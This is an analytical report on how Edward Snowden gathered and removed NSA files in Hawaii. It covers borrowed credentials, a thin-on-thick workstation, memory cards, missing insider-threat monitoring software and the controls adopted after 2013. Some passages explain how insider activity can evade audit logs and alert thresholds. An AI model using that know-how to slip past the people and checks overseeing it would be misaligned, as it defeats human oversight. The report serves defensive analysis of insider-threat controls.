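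Borrowing credentials also makes the audit log, which records who opened which file and when, unreliable. When an administrator reads a colleague's drive from his own account, a server that logs file access records the administrator's name. If he uses a borrowed certificate, the log shows the correct time and document but names the certificate's owner. An automatic check may not flag the access, because the owner was entitled to open the file.

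Splitting activity between accounts can also keep it below an alarm threshold. If a system raises an alert when one account opens 500 documents in a day, a person using five accounts could open 400 from each, or 2,000 in total, without setting it off. There is no public evidence that Snowden did this, but the risk is one reason security staff care about shared passwords even when everyone involved has a clearance.

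Investigators can sometimes find out who really used an account by comparing the log with other records. The Register, again relaying NBC's sources, reported that investigators were looking for accounts used while their owners were on vacation. One source called Snowden a "ghost user" whose activity was hard to trace. If the log also identifies the computer, investigators can look for an employee who seems to have logged on at someone else's desk. The civilian's certificate would have left such a sign if Snowden used it at his own terminal and the system recorded the machine.

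These checks don't work well when the borrower logs on during the owner's normal hours and opens the kind of documents the owner usually reads. Once investigators know that two people shared a credential, they can't be sure who made any entry under that name. The owner can blame the borrower for something he did himself, or come under suspicion for something he never saw. To tell their activity apart, investigators need to know when the sharing began, and the memo doesn't give that date.

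Reuters reported in November 2013 that the damage assessment was going slowly because Snowden had obscured some of the electronic traces of how he accessed NSA records. Reuters did not report whether borrowed credentials were the cause. In February 2014, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told senators that Snowden was "pretty skilled at staying below the radar" and attributed this to his technical ability and his job. But using a colleague's log-on takes very little technical ability, and the activity is logged under the colleague's name. A stolen password is much less useful when the system also requires a second proof of identity, such as a physical token. The NSA later moved to require a second proof from more of its high-risk users.

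## August 2012 to May 2013: taking the files out of the building

Snowden first saved the files on his personal network drive, according to the House Intelligence Committee. This moved them only within the NSA's network. When a fellow administrator asked in 2012 why the drive was so full, Snowden said he was downloading system patches. Some electronic copies of the House review omit those words, making them look redacted, but a cleaner transcription posted online as *Congressional Snowden Report* includes them.

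The excuse was a good one because installing patches was part of Snowden's job. It fits less well with his memoir, in which a complaint about storage led him to share his collection openly through Heartbeat. He may have told different people different things, or there may have been two complaints.

### The thin-on-thick workstation

In late August 2012, Snowden asked for a thin-on-thick workstation for his desk. He needed no special approval because these machines were already common at NSA Hawaii, where they saved the cost of replacing recently bought desktops.

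The virtual desktop looks much the same on a thin-on-thick workstation as on a thin client. But the workstation still has its own hard drive, and it may have a disc drive and USB ports that work unless someone disables them. The virtual desktop doesn't need most of this equipment, and someone could use it to copy files.

The committee wrote that the setup opened up a "loophole" for Snowden, but most of its explanation is secret. According to the released text, he knew that NSA networks logged everything users did on thick-client workstations while connected, and that auditing controls would alert security staff if he tried to remove data from the network. The government blacked out the next passage. After it, the committee notes that the copying in "Step 1" set off no alert for abnormal traffic, but the later steps are missing. The public therefore doesn't know how the files got from the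 network to the workstation, how Snowden dealt with the alert, or what exactly the loophole was.

The committee treats the transfer to removable media as a separate, later step, and in its footnotes it cites a March 2016 NSA document titled "Purpose of Functioning CD-ROM and USB Drive". In her page-by-page notes on emptywheel, Marcy Wheeler took this part of the review to mean that Snowden's computer had a working disc drive and USB port, and that he could copy data without a second person present, which is a reasonable reading. The committee argued elsewhere that a few simple changes, including disabling removable media on workstations that did not need it, would have greatly reduced what he took or stopped him altogether.

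Another footnote refers to the forensic work the NSA used to reconstruct Snowden's methods, so the agency probably knows much more about the missing steps than the public does. The committee found no evidence that the NSA knew about the vulnerability beforehand.

Unnamed officials told NBC early on that Snowden had used a "thin client" to reach NSA data from Hawaii, according to Privacy SOS's *If NSA doesn't know what Snowden took*. That description was close, but the officials or the reporters may have mistaken a similar machine for a thin client. A true thin client would have been a poor choice for getting files out.

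### The older computers in the memoir

Snowden writes in his memoir that he could not sort or copy the files on a networked NSA computer without attracting attention, because the agency logged everything. He switched to the night shift and invented a compatibility-testing project as an excuse to move the files onto older computers that were not connected to the agency's main networks, where he compressed and encrypted them. According to the Electrospaces essay *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record*, one of these computers was a Dell PC that he had found in a forgotten corner.

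Snowden and the committee both say that the files left through an ordinary desktop computer, that he moved them to removable media as a separate step, and that he made his preparations in about August 2012. There is little reason to doubt these points, because the committee wanted to portray him as a thief and he wanted to portray himself as a careful whistleblower.

The accounts differ on which machine he used. The Electrospaces essay suggests that the old Dell was the thin-on-thick workstation. It may have been, but the descriptions don't fully match. Such a workstation needs a network connection to show a desktop hosted on a server, whereas Snowden describes computers that were off the main networks. He also describes an old machine that nobody was using, while the committee describes desktops the site had recently bought. He could have used more than one computer, but nobody outside the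 government can check because of the redactions.

The House Intelligence Committee's account gives some indirect support to the claim that Snowden worked night shifts. His supervisors described him as chronically late and said he often didn't arrive until the afternoon, which he blamed on staying up to play video games. This second-hand evidence doesn't establish that he had a formal night shift, but it suggests that he was often in the tunnel after many of his colleagues had gone home.

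### Memory cards

Snowden says he carried the files out on mini and micro SD cards, the small memory cards used in cameras and phones. They contain so little metal that they are unlikely to set off a metal detector. But by his account, a single card could take up to eight hours to fill. A book review in the *Bowling Green Daily News* describes him spending entire shifts filling them.

Copying to the cards may therefore have taken more of his time than the automated downloading, which he could leave running. The number of cards is unknown because the committee counted documents rather than gigabytes. For example, 1.5 million documents averaging 200 kilobytes would total 300 gigabytes and fill about ten 32-gigabyte cards. At eight hours a card, that would take about ten nights, though compression would reduce the number of cards. Snowden writes that the whole collection eventually fitted on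 one drive.

He hid the cards in his sock, at the bottom of his pocket, and in his cheek, where he could swallow one if he had to. Accounts of the memoir differ on whether he also used a Rubik's Cube. According to the Electrospaces essay, he neither confirms nor denies hiding cards in one, but the Bowling Green Daily News quotes him as using the "pried-off square of a Rubik's cube". The direct quotation is better evidence than the essay's paraphrase. He also gave cubes to colleagues so that nobody would want a closer look at his.

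Snowden also chatted with the guards about the cube on his way out, because he had once worked in security and knew how dull the job was, according to the book-summary site Shortform's *Edward Snowden*. A reviewer for the New Statesman (2019) writes that he walked past them "day after day". How often he did this is uncertain, but the House committee says he had removed documents "multiple times" by April 2013.

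In June 2013, US officials gave a different account of the device, telling Dilanian and colleagues that Snowden had used a thumb drive, which the NSA supposedly barred from its buildings. The Week's *How Edward Snowden stole his cache of NSA secrets* describes him walking out with it in his pocket. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a memory card in a USB reader appears to a computer as a removable drive, much as a thumb drive does, and an official could easily have used the more familiar term. Snowden might also have used both. The cards are known mainly from his own account, and hiding a card in a Rubik's Cube makes a better story than carrying a thumb drive in a pocket. With either device, he would have needed a computer that could write to it.

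Officials had known about this risk for years. The Pentagon banned thumb drives after an infected one spread a worm through military networks in 2008, and later lifted the ban, according to The Register. It tightened the rules again in December 2010, after Chelsea Manning had used removable media to take documents, but the rules alone did not disable USB ports.

According to Shortform, Snowden worked at home with his laptop under a cotton blanket in case the FBI had bugged the house. He moved the files from the cards to a larger drive and encrypted them in several layers. He trusted the encryption enough to leave the drive in plain view on his desk.

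### The hacking unit's offer

Snowden was looking for a new job while he was removing files. According to the House Intelligence Committee, he passed the entrance test for Tailored Access Operations in September 2012 after finding the answers among the files he had copied. The claim came from Rick Ledgett, the NSA's deputy director, in an interview with Vanity Fair.

The unit offered him a post at GS-12 on the federal pay scale. He turned it down because he thought he deserved GS-15.

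The evidence that he applied to get at the unit's secrets is weak, and he may simply have wanted a better job. His résumé, on which he called himself a "Senior Advisor" and not a systems administrator, is dated June 28, 2012, two weeks before the mass downloads began and about two months before he asked for the workstation. The committee's account, in which he began removing documents and then spent several months applying for NSA jobs, therefore seems to start the job search too late. A person who cared only about access would also probably have accepted the lower salary.

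Snowden had decided to leak by the end of 2012. He first contacted Glenn Greenwald on December 1, 2012, and the filmmaker Laura Poitras on January 13, 2013, according to *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record*. He contacted both before he joined Booz Allen, so he took that job to add to a collection he already planned to leak.

### What Booz Allen added

On March 30, 2013, Snowden started as an analyst for Booz Allen at the NSA's Threat Operations Center, which helped defend US military networks against foreign hackers. He had previously worked as an administrator with rights over servers and folders. In his new job, he could search intercepted communications with XKEYSCORE, an NSA system for finding material in collected internet traffic. The House Intelligence Committee says that he could now reach more documents on NSA networks and that he later removed many of them.

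Snowden gave Barton Gellman of The Washington Post about 22,000 collection reports. They contained the text of roughly 160,000 intercepted emails and instant messages, not just descriptions of how the NSA collected them. The Electrospaces essay connects these reports with Snowden's job at Booz Allen. According to Greenwald's book, which the essay quotes, he took a pay cut for that job because it let him download the last files he felt he needed. If the reports did come from his time there, they are good evidence that the job gave him access to more material.

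On June 12, 2013, in Hong Kong, Snowden told the South China Morning Post that he had taken a job at Booz Allen because it let him see which computers around the world the NSA had broken into (Lam, *Snowden sought Booz Allen job to gather evidence on NSA surveillance*). When the newspaper asked whether he had gone there specifically to gather evidence of surveillance, he replied, "Correct on Booz" (Halperin, 2013, *Snowden joined contractor to spy on NSA*).

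In the memoir, he gives a broader reason, saying he wanted to see how analysts used the systems he had read about. He names different material in each of the three explanations, but in all of them he says he took the job for what it would let him see. The June 2013 statement deserves particular weight because he made it within three months of starting the job, and because admitting that he had planned the collection could only help a prosecutor.

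The new job gave Snowden more documents to copy but no easy way to take them out. His new desk had no thin-on-thick workstation, so he had to drive 20 minutes back to his old one after hours. According to the committee, nothing in his new work required him to visit the old building. Snowden writes that he copied the last set of documents in the weeks before he left, which is consistent with these trips.

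Snowden's return trips are the best evidence of how much he depended on his old workstation. He had only about a month in the new job, and he went back without a good explanation for being there instead of finding another way to get the files out. Nobody had withdrawn his access when he changed jobs, so weeks after leaving Dell he could still enter the building and use the workstation. The released text does not establish whether he still had administrator rights, how many trips he made, or whether anyone questioned him.

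### Departure and discovery

On May 10, 2013, before he left Hawaii, Snowden mailed encrypted backup copies of some of the files to several people, including the writer Jessica Bruder in New York, according to the Electrospaces essay, which draws on a Harper's Magazine article. Bruder's box was passed on to Poitras, who gave a copy of its contents to Bruder's friend Dale Maharidge, according to The Intercept's *The Strangers Who Got Snowden's Secrets in the Mail* (2017).

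On May 15, Snowden told his supervisor that he needed two weeks of unpaid leave for medical treatment on the US mainland. He had mentioned epilepsy before, so the request was plausible. Four days later he left his phone at home, paid cash for a ticket to Tokyo, and bought another there for Hong Kong, where he arrived on May 20. He had packed four laptops and several thumb drives full of NSA documents. One laptop was for secure communication, one was for ordinary use, one was a decoy, and one was kept off all networks.

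On emptywheel, Wheeler criticised the committee for taking its details of Snowden's flight from public reports. The criticism is fair for most of the committee's account of what happened after he reached Hong Kong, but the committee cites the NSA's timeline for his leave, departure and absence.

Snowden's leave ended on Friday, May 31. Booz Allen began looking for him on Monday, June 3, and reported him to the NSA's Office of Security on June 5, the day Greenwald published the first story. The House Intelligence Committee does not say whether the report or the story came first, or whether anyone at the NSA connected the missing contractor with the leaked document before Snowden identified himself four days later.

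Snowden's employer made the first formal report about him in this sequence, and it concerned his absence from work rather than the files. It came 328 days after the mass downloads began and 17 days after he left Hawaii. His leave request accounts for most of the 17 days, since nobody expected him at work before June 3.

The NSA had earlier signs of what he was doing. The fellow administrator had noticed the full network drive in 2012, but there is no public evidence that the matter went any further. The agency's systems had also kept useful records. By mid-June 2013, Mike Rogers, then chairman of the House committee, had said that Snowden "attempted to go places that he was not authorised to go" on the network, according to The Register, and investigators had identified the server he used. They appear to have worked this out only after the story broke.

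The NSA may still have received a warning sooner. In a heavily redacted part of the review, the committee cites an agency document called "Timing of Recollection and Security Flags". It is unclear from the title whether those flags date from Snowden's time in Hawaii or from the investigation afterwards. If there was an earlier warning, nobody acted on it in time to stop him from returning to his old desk or boarding the plane.

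## Why the Hawaii site lacked the monitoring software used elsewhere

While Snowden was copying files in Hawaii, other government sites were installing software to catch people doing this. The NSA's version came from a division of Raytheon, an American defence company, and the agency had not yet installed it where he worked. Reuters reported the delay in October 2013, in a story Dawn also published as *NSA delayed anti-leak software at base where Snowden worked* (2013). Reuters did not name the product. It said Hawaii lacked "the most up-to-date" software, so the site may have had older tools.

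### What the software does

Such software, usually called user activity monitoring, tracks what people do on their computers and raises an alert when something looks suspicious. Typically, a small program on each computer records events such as log-ons, opened files and copying to removable media, and sends the records to a central server. Some products also record keystrokes or take screenshots.

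The server then checks the records against rules. A fixed rule treats everyone alike, for example by raising an alert whenever anyone plugs in a USB drive. A baseline rule compares a person's activity with his past behaviour or with that of people in similar jobs. A baseline takes time to build, and if someone is already copying heavily when the software starts building it, the software may treat the copying as normal.

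Two people familiar with the software that monitored intelligence staff told The Washington Post that red flags could include downloading multiple documents and opening classified databases that the employee didn't normally use. The newspaper's story drew on a classified budget document that Snowden had supplied.

The Post also reported that the NSA had planned at least 4,000 investigations of suspicious staff activity after examining trillions of keystrokes. The agency rejected this reading in *Correcting The Record On "Possible Insider Threats"* (2013), saying that the 4,000 were periodic re-investigations of civilian employees, which intelligence rules require regardless of suspicion. If so, the number doesn't show how often the software raised alerts. Snowden wouldn't have been among the 4,000 in any case, because he was a contractor.

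### Orders and deadlines

The push for monitoring followed the WikiLeaks disclosures of 2010. That December, the White House set up a task force to tighten access to classified information. Its announced plans included monitoring activity on all the spy agencies' classified computer systems "to detect unusual behavior".

President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, on the security of classified information, on October 7, 2011. Congress also ordered a detection programme for the Defense Department, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Enacts Insider Threat Detection Program* (2011). The programme was supposed to stop people from exporting data without permission, or make any exported data unusable.

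Congress set separate deadlines for the intelligence agencies. According to *Senate Report 112-12*, each agency was to have an initial automated detection system by October 1, 2012, and a fully working one by October 1, 2013. A Senate statement in the Congressional Record (2011) presented automated detection as a way to prevent another disaster like WikiLeaks.

Section 304 of the intelligence authorization bill for the 2013 fiscal year pushed both dates back by a year, as summarised in LegiScan's *US SB3454*. Congress passed the bill in December 2012 and the President signed it on January 14, 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Authorization Legislation*. The administration had asked for the extra time, the Press Herald reported. According to the budget documents, the work of dealing with Manning's leaks had caused earlier delays.

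Even the original schedule would not have guaranteed that the software was running in time. Snowden's mass downloads began 81 days before the deadline for an initial system, and he left Hawaii more than four months before the deadline for full operation. Between the start of the downloads and his departure, an initial system was required for about three and a half months, until the President signed the extension, but it would not necessarily have covered every site.

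One official told Reuters that congressional oversight committees had repeatedly complained about how slowly agencies, including the spy agencies, were installing the software. Congress still approved the extra year, in the same month that Snowden first wrote to Glenn Greenwald.

The delays continued after Snowden left. emptywheel's *The Spooks Will Never Have Their Software Self-Spying Working* quotes a second Reuters story from October 2013, in which Reuters reported that the intelligence agencies had missed an October 1 deadline for full use and were warning of further delays. After the extension, only the initial system was due on that date. Reuters either confused the two milestones or used the original schedule.

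### The bandwidth explanation

The software was delayed in Hawaii mainly because the site had too little bandwidth to install it comfortably and make sure it worked, according to one unnamed official cited in a Reuters story that iTnews ran as *NSA's anti-leak upgrade hobbled by bandwidth issue*. Officials added that the same problem had made intelligence agencies in general slower to install such software than other parts of the government, including the Defense Department.

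Limited network capacity is a technically plausible explanation. The amount of data that monitoring software sends depends heavily on what it records. If it produced 50 megabytes a day for each of 2,700 people, the reported size of the Hawaii staff in 2007, the site would have to send 135 gigabytes a day, an average of 12.5 megabits per second. If it also took screenshots and produced 1 gigabyte per person a day, the average would rise to 250 megabits per second. The amounts per person are invented, but they show how a distant site could run short of capacity when headquarters did not.

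Reuters did not say whether the bandwidth shortage was inside the Hawaii site or on its connection to the mainland. If it was on the connection, the NSA could have stored and checked the records in Hawaii and sent only the alerts to headquarters. That would have required extra servers and perhaps extra staff, so there may have been good reasons to wait. Still, limited bandwidth explains the delay in installing the software better than it explains the lack of a substitute in the meantime. For example, searching existing logs for the names of a few download programs would have used very little capacity.

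The NSA neither confirmed nor denied the explanation. A spokeswoman declined to discuss the installation schedule and said the agency opened facilities only after meeting all regulatory, statutory and infrastructure requirements. She also said the leaks had forced the agency to speed up its work. Raytheon had no immediate comment. The released text of the House review mentions neither Raytheon nor bandwidth.

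Reuters also misdescribed Snowden's work in Hawaii. It treated his Booz Allen job as a systems administrator job and measured the delay from when he started it in the spring of 2013. By then he had been copying files for months in the old tunnel, but Reuters described the new building.

The tunnel probably lacked the software too, because the NSA is unlikely to have installed it first in a building that most of the staff had just left. The New York Times, as summarised by WGBH, also referred to the whole Hawaii facility when it reported that the site did not yet have a system that would have told supervisors Snowden was opening large numbers of highly classified documents.

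### Keeping logs, reviewing them and raising alerts

According to the House Intelligence Committee, the NSA's networks logged every action on an ordinary desktop workstation while it was connected. The Hawaii site lacked a good way to notice suspicious behaviour in those logs as it happened.

Logs are mainly useful afterward, when investigators know what to look for, because logging alone doesn't block a user or alert anyone. Within about two weeks of the first news story, investigators had identified the server Snowden used, which suggests that useful records existed all along.

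Reviewing logs means reading them or searching them for signs of trouble. This can uncover a leak before it becomes public, but it takes time, and reviewers usually look at only a sample. If, for example, an auditor checked one administrator's logs each working day, it would take about four years to cover the NSA's roughly 1,000 administrators. Unnamed sources told NBC that the agency hardly audited what an administrator like Snowden did.

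Real-time alerting software checks events as they arrive and notifies someone when they break a rule. Hawaii also had some alerting of this kind. The House committee refers to auditing controls that would have alerted security staff if Snowden tried to remove data from the network. He apparently got around these by using a thin-on-thick workstation. The committee also refers to alerts for abnormal network traffic, which his copying did not set off.

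| Control | What it does | What the public evidence says about Hawaii |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping logs | Records events for later use | The networks logged everything done on ordinary workstations while they were connected |
| Reviewing logs | Lets a person find problems in past activity | Little auditing of administrators, according to unnamed officials |
| Alerts on traffic and data removal | Warn staff about unusual transfers | In place, but the traffic alerts did not react to Snowden's copying |
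| Alerts on user behaviour | Warn staff when a person acts out of character | The Raytheon software was not yet installed |

The Hawaii site recorded a great deal and had alerts for certain kinds of transfer, but it lacked the newer software for judging each user's behaviour, so "no monitoring" overstates the problem.

James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told a Senate hearing on February 11, 2014, that Snowden knew about the safeguards, "such as they were", and took advantage of them. He also agreed with Senator Richard Blumenthal that the government had concentrated more on outside attackers than on insiders, according to the transcript in *Senate Hearing 113-571*.

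### Would headquarters have caught him?

Clapper told the same hearing that if Snowden had worked at NSA headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, "the likelihood is he would have been detected a great deal sooner". Braun of the Associated Press reasonably took this as an acknowledgement that Hawaii did not have the same level of security. Fox News reported Clapper as saying that officials would have detected Snowden at headquarters, but in the transcript he says only that earlier detection was likely.

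Investigators told The New York Times that the web crawler was a missed warning. According to Fox News, they added that apparently nobody was watching Hawaii for unauthorized activity. Time summarised them as saying that the NSA should easily have detected Snowden. Clapper told senators that the New York Times account was "probably accurate".

Snowden's job made heavy copying look normal. The House committee says the copying raised no traffic alert because of his transfers between SharePoint servers. Software that mainly measured volume might have missed such copying in Maryland too.

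Suppose an administrator normally moves 50,000 files a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the total usually varies) of 10,000, and an analyst normally opens 100, with a standard deviation of 30. The software raises an alert when a daily total is more than three standard deviations above normal. The administrator and the analyst then each start taking 4,900 extra files a day, which is Snowden's average if his collection is spread evenly over ten months. All the other numbers are invented.

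| | Administrator | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Normal files per day | 50,000 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 10,000 | 30 |
| Alert threshold | 80,000 | 190 |
| Average total with 4,900 extra files | 54,900 | 5,000 |
| Change from normal | Up 9.8 per cent | 50 times higher |
| Alert on an average day? | No | Yes |

The NSA could lower the administrator's threshold to 54,900, but if his daily totals followed a bell curve, he would cross it on about three ordinary days in ten. With 1,000 such administrators, security staff would get about 300 false alarms a day. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists raised this kind of problem in the Post story, saying that if 4,000 cases turned up only two or three real threats, the agency would need to adjust its threshold.

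The example assumes steady copying. If Snowden had taken 100,000 files in one day, the administrator's total would have reached 150,000, well above the threshold. He may never have exceeded his normal volume by that much, or the NSA may have set its traffic alerts very loosely for people in his job. The agency has not published the settings.

Software that checked for more than volume might have caught Snowden even if his total volume looked ordinary, because his other activity would have been harder to explain. He ran an unusual program, searched colleagues' personal drives, and copied files to removable media. If he used a colleague's certificate at his own terminal, the log-on may have looked odd too. The House Intelligence Committee included automatic detection of the malicious use of scraping tools among the "relatively simple changes" that would have greatly reduced his collection or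 stopped it.

But the committee presented this as a weakness of the intelligence agencies generally, not just of the Hawaii site, so headquarters may not have been able to detect misuse of those tools in 2012. No official has said publicly which alerts were running at Fort Meade then or which of them Snowden would have set off.

The location of the servers he copied from is another reason to doubt that the monitoring software would have caught him. He downloaded from internal websites of the NSA and other intelligence agencies, and many of their servers were presumably outside Hawaii. Staff at those sites could in principle have noticed one user in Hawaii requesting page after page, but there is no public evidence that anyone did. The Press Herald reported that the spy agencies' systems never detected him copying from different parts of the NSA's networks. If better-equipped sites missed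 his requests, it is less certain that they would have caught him if he had worked in Maryland.

The claim is strongest for the last weeks. By April 2013, Snowden was an analyst with no work reason to visit the old building. Software that took his new job into account could have flagged an analyst logging on at an administrator's old desk after hours and copying files. But in 2012, much of his copying looked like part of his job.

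Clapper said Snowden knew how the safeguards worked, so Snowden would probably have behaved differently at headquarters. Better monitoring might have caught him, slowed him down, or discouraged him from trying. Clapper's cautious wording is reasonable, since more monitoring would have given the NSA more chances to notice him. But there is no public evidence that headquarters would certainly have caught him.

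### The questions people asked him

People did notice some of what Snowden was doing. In 2012, a fellow administrator asked him why his network drive was so full, and he answered that he was downloading system patches. According to Fox News, The New York Times reported that someone questioned him at least once about how much data he was accessing, and that he said he was doing routine system maintenance.

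These may be two accounts of the same conversation, since the subject is much the same in both and installing patches is a kind of routine maintenance. Fox News does not say who asked the question in the Times version. If it was not the fellow administrator, at least two people had doubts and accepted similar answers.

Officials told NPR in September 2013 that people had also seen Snowden moving documents, which was part of his job. "He wasn't a ghost. He wasn't that clever. He did his job," one official said in KPBS's *Officials* (2013). According to WFDD's transcript of the broadcast, those who saw him accessing secret documents assumed he was doing his work. His supervisors did not realise he was making copies.

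This is hard to reconcile with NBC's source, who had called Snowden a "ghost user", and with Clapper's remark that he was good at "staying below the radar". The officials' account to NPR fits better with the questions about his drive. Some of his activity was visible, but he hid its purpose. The main exception is his use of a colleague's credentials, which could put the wrong name in the logs.

Snowden's answers were easy to check. A system patch is normally a program or an installation file, while much of what he collected was reports, presentations and memos. Anyone with permission to list the files on his drive could probably have seen the difference in a few minutes. But the fellow administrator may have had no duty to investigate, and there is no public evidence that he reported the matter to security staff.

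Monitoring software can flag that an administrator has copied an unusual number of files, but a person then has to find out why. If that person had asked Snowden or his supervisor, they would probably have said that moving files was his job. The Raytheon software would have helped most if its alerts had gone to security staff who were independent of his office and who looked at the files themselves.

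### Did he choose Hawaii because of the weak monitoring?

The Times said that Snowden had exploited lower security standards in Hawaii, according to WGBH. There is no public evidence that he moved there because of them, and the unredacted text of the House review gives no reason for the move.

Snowden is unlikely to have chosen Hawaii because it lacked the monitoring software. He arrived at the end of March 2012, six months before the first deadline for automated detection at any intelligence agency, so he would have needed to know which sites would get the software late. He had also just spent several months on leave from Dell, and the new job was similar to the ones he had already done for the company. The committee was eager to show that he had planned his actions, so it would probably have mentioned this motive if it had good evidence, although the government could have blacked out that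 passage.

Snowden clearly learned about the site's weaknesses later. He knew what the networks logged, and after changing jobs in 2013 he kept driving back to a workstation where he could take files out. But that workstation was a separate weakness from the missing Raytheon software, and no public source shows that he knew the software was missing.

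## 2013 onward: new limits on NSA administrators and what auditors found

The House Intelligence Committee listed three fairly simple controls that it believed would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he took. The NSA could have automatically detected the misuse of scraping tools, disabled removable media on the workstations of people who did not need it for their work, and required a second authorized person to take part in or approve any transfer to removable media, a rule known as two-person control.

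### What each control would have blocked

Detecting scraping tools would have worked earliest, during the bulk downloads of summer 2012. A search for wget by name would have been easy to evade, since anyone can rename a program, and Snowden later said he wrote his own scrapers. It would have been harder to evade software that looked for suspicious behaviour, such as one account requesting thousands of web pages in numerical order. Someone would still have had to decide that the downloads were misuse, even though administrators had good reasons to run such tools and Snowden says his boss had approved Heartbeat.

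Disabling removable media would have stopped Snowden at the last step, when he copied files onto memory cards. But the committee's version of this control exempted people with a work reason, and Snowden may have had one. Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, said that Snowden's job was to move data and that he had access to thumb drives as an administrator, according to *Alexander*, a report by the US military news service DVIDS. The control would have worked better in the spring of 2013, when Snowden was an analyst with no work reason to copy files at his old desk. Disabling the ports there when he left Dell would have made his after-hours trips useless.

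Two-person control covers people who do need removable media. By Snowden's account, a card took up to eight hours to fill, so he would have needed a colleague's company or approval repeatedly. The second person is the weak point, since one colleague apparently accepted his story about system patches and another typed a certificate password at his terminal. A second person who opened a few of the files would probably have stopped the copying, but one who only stood by might have let it go ahead. This still looks like the strongest of the three controls, provided it covered every working USB port, including those on thin-on-thick workstations.

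### Toxen's critique

Bob Toxen argued in *The NSA and Snowden*, a 2014 article for the engineering magazine ACM Queue, that the NSA had not followed its own advice. Some 30 years earlier, the agency had written the Orange Book, a standard for computers that hold data at several levels of classification. Toxen, who had worked on a system built to that standard, wrote that it requires two administrators to make a change, such as adding an account or widening an existing account's access. The first puts the change into a queue, and the second, who cannot enter changes himself, has to approve it before it takes effect.

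Toxen estimated that another 1,000 administrators, in a workforce of perhaps 80,000 employees and contractors, would cost about 1 per cent of the payroll. However, requiring approval for account changes would not have stopped most of the collection, because Snowden's ordinary clearance already gave him access to most of the files.

His plan for transfers deals more directly with how the files got out. It uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can lock data with a person's public key but only that person's private key can unlock it.

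1. Only one program on each computer can write to a USB drive, and it encrypts everything it writes.
2. The administrator making the transfer has to name a colleague. The program uses the colleague's public key and refuses the administrator's own.
3. He takes the drive to the destination computer, where a matching program moves the files, still encrypted, to the colleague's account.
4. The colleague unlocks her private key with a passphrase and a fingerprint or badge, and decrypts the files.

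An administrator who took the drive home would have files he could not read. But Toxen's plan works only if the people who move data have neither administrator rights on the computers nor physical access to them, since either would let them bypass the program. Toxen called the implementation trivial, and he may be right that many programmers could write the software in a day or two, but splitting the jobs is harder. Snowden both moved data and ran servers, and he says he was the only employee in his office. Under the plan, even a small site would need one group to move data and another to run the computers.

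Toxen also wanted the NSA to track and limit how many documents each person opened and how fast. The limit might have to be very high for administrators who move files in bulk. But unlike an alert, a limit slows the copying even when nobody responds.

Toxen was too confident about searches at the door. He wrote that a one-minute scan with a handheld metal detector would have found any flash memory device, but Snowden says he used memory cards because they contain so little metal. Toxen also assumed that Snowden's job involved carrying data between computers on a thumb drive. Officials told NPR that Snowden moved sensitive documents from an intranet site to a more secure location, which he may have done over the network.

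### Secure the Net

The NSA began a programme of changes called Secure the Net in June 2013. It had 40 measures in three groups: tighter controls on computer systems, tighter controls on data, and more oversight of staff. The number varied over time. In December 2013, Richard Ledgett, who led the agency's response to the leaks, told Reuters there were 41.

Alexander announced the best-known measure to the House committee on June 18, 2013, less than two weeks after the first news story. Anyone copying data from a secure NSA network to a portable device would need a second person present, Sampson reported for the Daily Dot. Alexander later said server rooms were locked and only a team of two could enter, according to a news report that the security expert Bruce Schneier quoted in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*. Alexander added that the agency had about 15,000 sites to fix and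 that this would take time.

Lonny Anderson, the NSA's technology director, wanted to end what he called administrators' anonymity. He told Foreign Policy, which SBS cited, that if the agency had been negligent, it was in letting Snowden move documents unwatched. By September 2013, according to WGBH, the agency had put the places where staff could use thumb drives under two-person control. It also planned to tag sensitive documents so that only people who needed them could open them and supervisors could see what those people did with them. Tagging matters because thousands of people could read much the same material as Snowden with their ordinary clearance, and two-person control did not restrict that access.

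Anderson gave the fullest description of the new procedure a year after the leaks, in an interview for Welna's *NSA Implementing Fix To Prevent Snowden-Like Security Breach* (2014). An administrator would have to badge into a room with someone else. To open a rack, the cabinet that holds the servers, he would need another person to issue the key, and to change the operating software he would have to call yet another person. A thief would therefore have to deceive or recruit several colleagues. Anderson said the agency was "not completely there yet".

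William Binney, a former technical director at the NSA, told Welna that this was "a crazy way to do it". He argued that people, unlike software, get tired and take breaks. Binney said that in 1992 or 1993 he had proposed a program to record every keystroke on NSA computers, and that the agency rejected it because analysts did not want to be watched. He believed it would have identified Snowden right away. Anderson disagreed, but he conceded that the agency could not have people watching one another continuously.

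Both views had merit. Software can monitor thousands of computers all night, which people cannot do, while two-person control can prevent an action before anyone has found it suspicious. The two methods complement each other, and Secure the Net included both.

The director wanted all the measures finished by June 2015, but progress was slow. According to the House Intelligence Committee, many were incomplete in July 2014, including the fairly simple step of requiring administrators to prove their identity in two ways. Congress also ordered a two-person rule for all "Tier 3" administrators, apparently those with the most powerful rights, and for some in Tier 2. In June 2015, the NSA told the intelligence committees that it had completed 34 of the 40 measures. By August 2016, it seems to have finished only two more, since four were still outstanding.

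### The plan to cut administrators by 90 per cent

On August 8, 2013, Alexander told a conference in New York that the NSA was reducing its system administrators by about 90 per cent, though "not fast enough", according to The Fiscal Times. That would have left around 100. The Washington Times (2013) reported that the agency would make the cut over several years by moving to a cloud system, in which machines would move and store sensitive data. The agency said the effort had begun before the leaks and had since sped up, according to a Reuters story quoted on the blog leroyhurt (2013).

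In *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins* (2013), Schneier doubted that the NSA's plan to cut 90 per cent of its system administrators would work. He asked whether any administrator believed a machine could do 90 per cent of the job, and argued that an agency with so much computing power would always need thousands of trusted people to run it. Toxen objected that the NSA was cutting administrators when it should have been hiring more to check one another's work.

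With a tenth as many administrators, the NSA has fewer people who could betray it in this way, but each of them may control far more data. Anderson told AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, that some people thought storing data together in the cloud would expose more of it to an insider than keeping each type in its own repository. He was confident that the NSA could secure it better in the cloud. That could be true if the cloud controlled access to each document, but otherwise a single administrator there could do more damage than Snowden did.

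The plan is well documented, but there is no public evidence that the NSA carried it out. The number of people with privileged access, a larger group that includes administrators, rose steadily in the years after Alexander's speech. The number of administrators could still have fallen, but the government has not released the figures.

### The audit of August 2016

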